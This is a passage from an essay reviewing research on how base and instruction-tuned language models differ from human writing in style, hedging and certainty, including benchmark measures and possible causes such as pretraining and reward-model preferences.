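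The numerator is the average gap between the human and model continuations, and the denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts.

Most models moved the texts towards the informational end. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B stayed closest to the human style overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between two parts of the same human text. The tuned version sometimes failed completely, giving very similar scores to texts that should have differed.

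The base models received only a text to continue, while the tuned models also received an instruction to write at least 5,000 words in the same style. The benchmark also compares two versions of GPT-3.5, but that comparison is weak evidence about base models. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts used for the benchmark, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček explain that the version that would serve as the base had already been instruction-tuned.

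Other research points in the same direction. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *Do LLMs write like humans?* According to Alex Reinhart's annotated reading list *llm style*, they found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 wrote in a dense, rather academic style even when asked for fiction or television scripts. The base version of Llama was much closer to human writing, as Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) report in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*

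A long sample gives a model a style to copy, so Nieth and colleagues instead described the situation and let seven tuned models infer the register. For example, a prompt might give the ages and occupations of two speakers and the topics of their conversation. The five registers were conversation, research papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. The researchers counted Biber's features in 600 texts of each kind and measured the distance between human and model writing:

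$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{human}, \text{human})} + \overline{k(\text{model}, \text{model})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{human}, \text{model})}$$

Here k is a similarity score for two texts, which is 1 if their feature counts are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The bars denote averages over pairs. If models wrote just like people, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. Two samples of human texts were almost always within 0.0025 of each other.

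Every model was further from people than that in every register. The gap was especially large in conversation, where all seven models were less involved than real speakers. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. Model size did not determine which models came closest to people. The Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B, an open model, came closest in research papers and how-to articles.

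These studies suggest that a tuned model adapts its style to the genre but keeps some of its own style in every genre. The pattern also holds when models imitate individual writers. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual review writers, but each model's imitations still formed a separate cluster when the researchers mapped them by style.

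### Hedges and modal verbs

A shift towards informational writing should usually mean fewer hedges and fewer emphatic words, leaving more plain assertions. This is only an inference, because a text can also become more informational through longer words and more nouns while keeping all its hedges. Neither Milička and colleagues nor Nieth and colleagues discuss hedges separately, although both counted them among their features.

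In a 2024 study by Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura, summarised in *llm style*, students learning English used more modal verbs and more markers of certainty and doubt in their essays than ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did on the same topic. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and language learners may rely on phrases like "I think" more than other writers do.

Editing may also remove first-person hedges. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits, while people's own revisions changed most kinds of word by less than 5%. A model that removes the "I" from "I suspect the bridge is unsafe" has to drop the hedge or make it impersonal, as in "the bridge may be unsafe". The study did not report which models did more often.

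### Where the upward tilt comes from

Belem and colleagues consider three explanations for the tilt in certainty. The first is that models strengthen claims they support and weaken claims they don't. The researchers measured each model's support for the scientific claims and found no meaningful relationship with the changes in certainty (rank correlation about −0.1). This fits the other evidence that a model's wording is partly separate from its knowledge.

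The second possible explanation is that models learn in pretraining how each genre expresses certainty and apply those conventions when they rewrite. This would explain why asking for news added mostly increases in certainty. It explains less well why several models distorted certainty so much more often than human journalists did, unless the models exaggerate the genre's conventions. That is plausible, since other studies have found such exaggeration in literary writing. *llm style* describes a 2025 study by Kirilloff and colleagues in which ChatGPT imitated nineteenth-century novelists and overused features that readers might consider literary.

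The third is that post-training rewards fluent, decisive answers. Zhou and colleagues' results on reward models make this plausible, but those results concern answers to questions, not rewriting. People may also like a model's edits. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) prompted GPT-3.5 to improve passages from research papers, and 20 specialists generally found the new versions clearer and more exciting. If the raters whose choices train reward models have similar tastes, and the more exciting versions also tend to sound more certain, preference training could strengthen the tilt.

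The style studies found that base models were closer to human writing, which shows that post-training changes style as a whole. They don't show that it changes certainty during rewriting, so they aren't enough to choose between the second and third explanations. The tilt could also come from both stages, with pretraining supplying the confident phrases of science journalism and post-training making the model use them more often.

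Belem and colleagues tested only tuned models, so an obvious next step is to give their sentences to a base model and its tuned version. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompt would need a few examples of rewritten sentences, and both models should see the same ones. Each example rewrite would have to sound as certain as its original, because a base model would probably copy any change in certainty.
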